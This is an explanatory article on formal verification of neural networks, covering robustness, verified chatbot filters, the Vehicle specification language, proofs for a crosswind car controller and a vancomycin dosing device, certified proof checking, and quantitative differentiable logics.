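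The classification rows also show that standard robustness alone can mean little. The Lipschitz-trained network for traffic signs kept its output stable under small changes to 97% of the images, but provably kept the correct label for only 4.5%. A useless network that returned the same output for every image would score 100% for standard robustness.

Robustness attracts so much attention partly because engineers can state it without describing what a picture shows. For most perception tasks, nobody can write down what a correct network would do. Imperial College London's page on the project with Katz calls this "the problem of the missing spec", since it is hard to say what counts as a bug without a specification. There is usually no mathematical description of the inputs a network will receive in use either, so engineers make do with small regions around the training examples, as Cordeiro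 and colleagues explain. This approximation is reasonable for images, because a slightly altered picture is still a picture, but much less reasonable for sentences.

### Verifying a chatbot's filter

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that a small network would recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is a machine, in any wording, including "Aren't you a chatbot?" and misspelt versions. A chatbot would need to do this if a law required it to admit that it is a machine whenever a user asks. The paper is in the February 2026 issue of the *European Journal of Applied Mathematics*, according to Heriot-Watt University's list of Komendantskaya's research.

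They used 6,800 questions and remarks from the R-U-A-Robot data set, and 2,917 medical and non-medical queries for a second filter that would stop a chatbot from giving medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence into a vector, here a list of 30 numbers. This step, called embedding, should place sentences with similar meanings close together. A network with about ten thousand weights then sorts the vectors into two classes, and the verifier checks whether all the vectors in some region get the same label.

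The obvious region to verify is a small cube around each sentence. With ε = 0.005, the verifier ERAN proved the ordinary network robust in 88.67% of the cubes for the robot questions and 97.86% for the medical queries. Casadio and colleagues generated thousands of variants of the original sentences by adding typing errors, altering words and, for the medical queries, rephrasing. The proofs were of little practical use because only 1.95% of the robot variants and 0.09% of the medical ones fell inside any cube. Most points in the space correspond to no sentence, so a proof that covers infinitely many vectors may apply to very few sentences.

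Cubes ten times as wide, which in 30 dimensions have 10³⁰ times the volume, contained far more variants but were much harder to verify. Casadio and colleagues therefore fitted the regions to variants of each sentence. From "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" they made six variants, embedded all seven sentences and, after rotating the data for a tighter fit, drew the smallest box around them. They then used adversarial training, searching for errors only inside these boxes. The table compares the boxes with the wider cubes (ε = 0.05), using Marabou as the verifier. In the adversarial training column, each network was trained on the same kind of region that Marabou checked.

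| Data | Region | Verified, ordinary training | Verified, adversarial training | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Cubes | 1.79% | 18.46% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | Boxes from altered words | 11.69% | 45.12% | 47.67% |
| Medical queries | Cubes | 37.96% | 62.57% | 28.49% |
| Medical queries | Boxes from rephrasings | 61.57% | 82.24% | 28.74% |

The boxes are clearly easier to verify than cubes of roughly similar volume. Their advantage in covering new sentences is less certain. It is negligible on the medical queries, and on the robot questions the test variants came partly from the same rules that had produced the boxes. Adding variants to the training data without adversarial training lowered the rate for the medical boxes from 61.57% to 38.22%, which fits the view that examples alone do not make a network robust.

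A harder problem is that the distance between vectors only roughly reflects the difference in meaning. When Casadio and colleagues had the chatbot Vicuna rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If that sentence's vector lies inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that the network will label it wrongly. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between vectors and sentences the embedding gap, and they propose that researchers report how often verified regions contain sentences of the wrong class.

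A false alarm may be tolerable in a safety filter, since answering an innocent question with "I am a chatbot" does little harm. Missing a real robot question is worse. Training with a broader mix of variants raised the share of altered robot questions that the filter caught from 71.86% to 94.66%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 94.77% to 81.25%.

The proofs also cover only the small network that sorts the vectors, not the study's embedding models, the smallest of which has 22 million parameters. Verifiers have improved, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge. Proofs of this kind are therefore practical for a small filter attached to a chatbot, but far from feasible for the large language model behind it.

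### Rules for self-driving cars

Komendantskaya, Luca Arnaboldi and Daggitt argued for verification in an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Heriot-Watt University's record of the article, *The Conversation Article*, dates it to 6 April 2021. Robohub republished it as *Perfecting self-driving cars*.

They argued that testing could not make self-driving cars trustworthy, because roads produce endless new situations. A car that stops for pedestrians 99% of the time would be a success in a research laboratory but "a killing machine in the real world". They said engineers should teach cars a version of the highway code and prove that the cars obey it in every situation. As a precedent, the article cited researchers' verification of a network for preventing collisions between aircraft.

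The highway code is harder to formalise than that precedent suggests. It tells drivers what they "must never" do, but its rules sometimes conflict. For example, a driver may have to cross a solid white line to avoid a child. According to the article, lawyers, security experts, engineers and policymakers, as well as programmers, have to decide which rule takes priority and how much risk is acceptable. AISEC was to build them a shared tool, with a "mission control panel" for monitoring and adapting the rules. The team hoped to have a first experimental prototype by 2024.

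The article also said that self-driving cars had not progressed beyond testing, and called verification "the final roadblock". But Waymo, a sister company of Google, had opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, and by 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in several American cities. Waymo's public case for safety rests mainly on road testing, simulation and crash statistics. Formal proof was therefore not needed to put driverless cars on the road, although the argument that testing cannot cover every situation still holds.

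AISEC ended in May 2025. The closest thing to the promised tool is Vehicle, a language developed by Daggitt, Komendantskaya and others for writing neural network specifications. Cordeiro and colleagues list it among the prototypes in their field. Vehicle lets a programmer state a property once and send it to a verifier, but it is for specialists and lacks the control panel that lawyers and policymakers were meant to share.

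## Proving whole systems safe: the Vehicle language and current work

A verifier such as Marabou can prove that a steering network's output stays within certain limits for every permitted input. It cannot prove that the car stays on the road, because the car's position also depends on the wind, sensor errors and every earlier steering command. Much of Komendantskaya's current work is about proving that cyber-physical systems (physical machines controlled by software) are safe when part of the software is a neural network.

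Theorem provers can be used to reason about wind and motion, but they work poorly on neural networks. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest network verified entirely inside a theorem prover had a few hundred neurons. Network verifiers can handle much larger networks, but they only check properties of inputs and outputs. Training software uses yet another notation. Engineers therefore had to write the same property three times and trust that the versions agreed.

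In the Vehicle language, users write a specification once. The compiler turns it into a loss function (a penalty used in training), queries for Marabou, and a statement that a theorem prover can use. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations for training and for Marabou are faithful to the specification, but their proof did not cover the translation for theorem provers.

### A car in a crosswind

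Their example adapts a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990. A car drives along a straight road 6 units wide, so each edge is 3 units from the centre. A crosswind can shift by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre with an error of at most 0.25. The controller, a small neural network, takes the current reading *x* and the previous reading *y* and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity.

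A good correction is *y* − 2*x*. If the readings go from 1 to 2, the car is drifting by 1 per step and is 2 away from the centre. It needs −1 to stop the drift and −2 to return, which makes −3, and *y* − 2*x* is also 1 − 4 = −3. The specification lets the network miss this value by up to 1.25:

if |*x*| ≤ 3.25 and |*y*| ≤ 3.25, then |controller(*x*, *y*) + 2*x* − *y*| < 1.25.

To see why this keeps the car on the road, let *p* be its position now and *q* its position one step earlier. Without a correction, the car would repeat its last movement, *p* − *q*, plus any shift in the wind. So

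next position = *p* + (*p* − *q*) + shift + correction.

The readings are *x* = *p* + *e* and *y* = *q* + *d*, where *e* and *d* are sensor errors. The correction is *y* − 2*x* + *r*, where *r* is the network's deviation from the ideal value. After substitution, *p* and *q* cancel:

next position = shift + *r* − 2*e* + *d*.

The absolute value of the right-hand side is always less than 1 + 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is within 3.25, so the specification applies again, and the same argument holds for every later step.

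Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give the general form of this proof. Call the specification ψ. The proof has two parts:

1. The trained network has property ψ.
2. For every controller *f*, if *f* has property ψ, then the whole system with *f* in it is safe.

Marabou proves the first part, and a theorem prover proves the second. The second part does not involve the network's weights, so only the first needs a new proof after retraining. Automated tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together rarely get beyond a few hundred time steps, whereas this proof covers any number of them. Samuel Teuber and colleagues had already split a proof this way, but joined the halves by hand.

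### The embedding gap

Networks train best on numbers of similar size, so the program rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, by adding 4 and dividing by 8, before passing it to the car's network. The limit of 3.25 becomes 0.90625. The original safety rule is hard to recognise in the resulting queries. In one of the two, Marabou has to look for inputs *x*₀ and *x*₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 for which the output plus 16*x*₀ − 8*x*₁ is at least 5.25.

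Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the rescaled numbers a network uses with proofs about real quantities. In Vehicle, the user writes both the rule and the rescaling in ordinary units, and the compiler derives the query. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to those units. This works because the rescaling is a short formula. The gap that Casadio and colleagues found in language systems is harder to close because the conversion from sentences to numbers is itself a large neural network.

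The 2025 version of Vehicle exported proofs only to Agda. The 2026 version also supports Rocq, Isabelle and the industrial prover Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues repeated the crosswind proof in all four. Supporting each prover took under 1,000 lines of new compiler code, compared with about 64,000 for training and verification. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle also stores a digital fingerprint of the network, so the proof stops working if someone changes the network file.

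The 2025 paper calls the car "a toy scenario". A real car also has to reach a destination and avoid obstacles, and describing its surroundings takes far more than one number for the wind.

### A device that doses antibiotics

The more ambitious example is a medical device that gives a patient vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes the device in detail. Every 12 hours, a neural network sets the dose from the drug's concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

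In their model, a dose *D* contributes the following concentration after time *t*:

*C*(*D*, *t*) = *D* · *k*ₐ / (*V*(*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ)) · (e^(−*k*ₑ*t*) − e^(−*k*ₐ*t*))

Here *k*ₐ and *k*ₑ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and *V* is the volume of blood. The curve rises to a peak and then falls. Marabou cannot handle exponentials, but the safety condition can be written without them, because for a given patient the peak always comes at the same time and its height is a fixed multiple of the dose. Suppose the safe limit is 20, the current concentration is 14, and each unit of the drug adds at most 0.3. Any dose up to 20 units is then safe, because 14 + 0.3 × 20 = 20. This condition is linear, so Marabou can check it.

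The rest of the argument is a Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines. It assumes that doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next. The concentration left from earlier doses is therefore falling whenever a new one is given, so the total never exceeds the concentration at that moment plus the new dose's peak. The network keeps that sum within the limit, so the concentration is also below the limit when the next dose is due. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first such proof in a general-purpose theorem prover to cover a continuously changing system over unlimited time.

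The system is far from a usable device. Its network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, with about nine thousand weights, and was trained on data from 50 simulated patients. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the system treats infections. The theorem sets only an upper limit, so a device that gave almost no antibiotic would also satisfy it.

The model of the body is also simple. It treats the patient as a single container, although more accurate models of vancomycin exist. It assumes that the patient swallows the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin through a drip for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The formal total includes only the doses that the network has chosen, not any drug in the blood at the start. The same reasoning should extend to that case, but the theorem as stated does not cover it.

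The Rocq proof works for any patient whose *k*ₐ and *k*ₑ are positive and different, but Marabou checks the network for only one set of values at a time. Each new patient needs another run, and the guarantee no longer holds if a doctor has the wrong values or if the values change as the kidneys weaken.

### Who checks the verifier?

In both examples the theorem prover accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom. But verifiers are large programs with bugs, and they round numbers, so their answers can be wrong. The field's annual competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

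Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network, but it is harder to check a verifier's answer that no counterexample exists. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues leave Marabou itself unverified and use a much simpler program to check the evidence Marabou produces. They wrote this checker, Imarabou, in Imandra and presented it at a theorem-proving conference in 2025.

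The evidence relies on Farkas' lemma, a result about systems of linear equations. In a small example, a network computes its output as *y* = 2*f*₂ − *f*₁, where *f*₁ is at least 0 and *f*₂ is at most 1, and the task is to check whether *y* can lie between 4 and 5. It cannot, because the equation requires 2*f*₂ − *f*₁ − *y* to be 0, but the limits allow it to be at most 2 − 0 − 4 = −2. For a larger network, Marabou supplies a list of multipliers that combine many equations into one contradiction of this kind, and the checker only has to do the arithmetic. Marabou also splits the problem into cases according to which neurons are switched on, and each case needs its own contradiction.

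An earlier checker, written in C++, could still make rounding errors. Imarabou uses exact arithmetic, and Desmartin and colleagues proved its core correct, including its use of Farkas' lemma. Their proof of the rest, including that the cases cover every possibility, is incomplete. Imarabou is slower than the C++ checker, and Vehicle does not yet use it.

Exact arithmetic also does not solve a different rounding problem. The proof is about a network that calculates with real numbers, but the network in the car or the pump rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues met this problem when judging the competition. The software that runs the network can affect whether a counterexample very close to the boundary counts. No neutral answer exists, so their rules fix one version of the software.

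### Turning logic into a training penalty

To train a network on a specification, Vehicle uses a differentiable logic, which translates formulas into penalties. Casadio and colleagues' training with logical constraints uses the same kind of translation. Even "and" is difficult to translate. Suppose a network must satisfy A and B, and misses A by 3 and B by 2. If the penalty is the larger number, 3, then reducing the miss on B from 2 to 1 leaves the penalty unchanged, so training does not encourage it. If the penalty is the sum, it falls from 5 to 4, but "A and A" now has twice the penalty of A, even though they mean the same thing.

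Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no operation can have all the desirable properties: responding to every improvement, treating "A and A" as A, and giving the same result wherever the brackets are placed. Existing logics differ in which property they lack. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) argues that experiments alone cannot settle which logic is best, and that the field needs a common mathematical theory.

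Komendantskaya and her colleagues propose quantitative linear logic. It builds on linear logic, in which one cannot freely copy or discard a statement. For penalties *a* and *b*, its version of "and" is

(1/*p*) log(e^(*pa*) + e^(*pb*)).

With *p* = 1, the penalty in the example is 3.31, and it falls to 3.13 when B improves. With *p* = 10, it is almost exactly 3, the larger of the two numbers. A low *p* therefore gives training a clearer signal, and a high *p* comes closer to ordinary logic. The drawback is that "A and A" has a slightly higher penalty than A alone.

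*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026), accepted for the POPL 2027 programming languages conference, explains what a nonzero penalty means. For an earlier logic, DL2, researchers had proved that the penalty is 0 exactly when the specification holds. In practice training never reaches exactly 0, and the theorem gave no meaning to a penalty of 0.1. In the new logic, proofs have numerical strengths, and a specification with penalty *L* holds to degree e^(−*L*). A penalty of 0.1 means a degree of about 0.90, and a penalty of 1 means about 0.37.

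The theorem covers only specifications without "for every". Robustness and the crosswind rule both require that phrase, so the theory does not yet cover the properties that Vehicle's users most want. A high degree also does not replace verification.

The first experiments are promising. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained networks with several logics and checked them with Marabou. For handwritten digits, Marabou proved classification robustness in 46.0% of cases with the new logic, at most 10.4% with DL2, and none with the other logics. The new logic's results varied widely, with a spread of 23.2 points. For pictures of clothing, the networks had to avoid confusing garments with footwear, and Marabou proved this in 97.4% of cases with the new logic and 31.0% with DL2.

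### Are specifications unavoidable?

In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) argues that property specification is inevitable for learned programs as well as for ordinary ones. Programmers usually turn to machine learning when they have examples but cannot write down the rules, so a learned program might seem to need no specification. But a network cannot learn robustness from examples alone, she argues. She wants languages for writing programs that contain neural networks and come with proofs of their own correctness, extending an older idea called "proof-carrying code".

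Her argument shows that some important properties have to be stated, but not that all of them can be. Even her own example is difficult for today's tools to handle. A car closing on the one in front at speed *v*, with brakes that slow it at rate *B*, needs a gap of more than *v*²/(2*B*) to stop in time. This condition contains a square, and Marabou accepts only linear conditions.

Komendantskaya's 2026 invited talk, with six co-authors, is titled *Specification is All You Need*, according to Heriot-Watt University's list of her papers. She was a keynote speaker at that year's ICFEM conference in Southampton in November, according to ICFEM's *The 27th International Conference on Formal Engineering Methods* (2026). The title plays on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper behind today's language models. Taken literally, it is a stronger claim than her 2025 paper makes, because that paper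 also calls for better interfaces, proof certificates and training methods.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at the AI company Anthropic, makes the opposing case in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He mainly objects that a proof is about a mathematical model, which may leave out whatever causes the harm. This applies to small controllers too. If the wind shifts by 2 instead of 1, the crosswind theorem no longer guarantees the car's safety. But the proof for such a controller makes only a few assumptions, all written down, so engineers can measure whether they hold and design the car to slow down when one fails.

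The objection is much stronger against proofs about general-purpose models, because nobody can list every situation such models will encounter or define harm in all of them. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the formal methods company Galois, compares a specification to a map, which leaves out most of the territory. The programming language Rust, for example, guarantees that a program has no memory errors but doesn't restrict what else the program does. Daggitt and colleagues, including Komendantskaya, accept that the lack of specifications makes Vehicle hard to apply to language and vision.

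Size is the other obstacle, although the tools are improving. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, supports many network designs, including transformers, the type used in chatbots. But a typical problem is to check whether a classifier is robust around one image, which is far narrower than checking whether a chatbot is safe. Marabou did not compete, but a new common format for specifications, VNN-LIB 2.0, should make it easier to connect Vehicle to the 13 tools that did.

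### Current projects

ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, has supported the work on quantitative logic through its Safeguarded AI programme. Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey held the grant, "Predicate Quantitative Logics for Safe Machine Learning", from September 2024 to August 2026. Predicate logics include "for every", which is still missing from the main theorem. Her grants page listed no successor as of May 2026.

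She is also a co-investigator in D2AIR, a doctoral training centre for dependable robotics that Heriot-Watt and the University of Edinburgh run together. It is due to fund 88 students between July 2024 and the end of 2032. Komendantskaya leads the centre's training in verification, according to the announcement of her Oxford talk, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*.

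Two companies have supported doctorates under her supervision. From 2022 to 2025, Imandra funded Remi Desmartin's doctorate, which led to the proof checker. SLB, the energy technology company formerly known as Schlumberger, was a partner in one doctorate from 2023 to 2025 and is a partner in another, from 2026 to 2031, on training models to satisfy logical constraints. Its industrial supervisor, Michael John Williams, also co-authored the vancomycin study.
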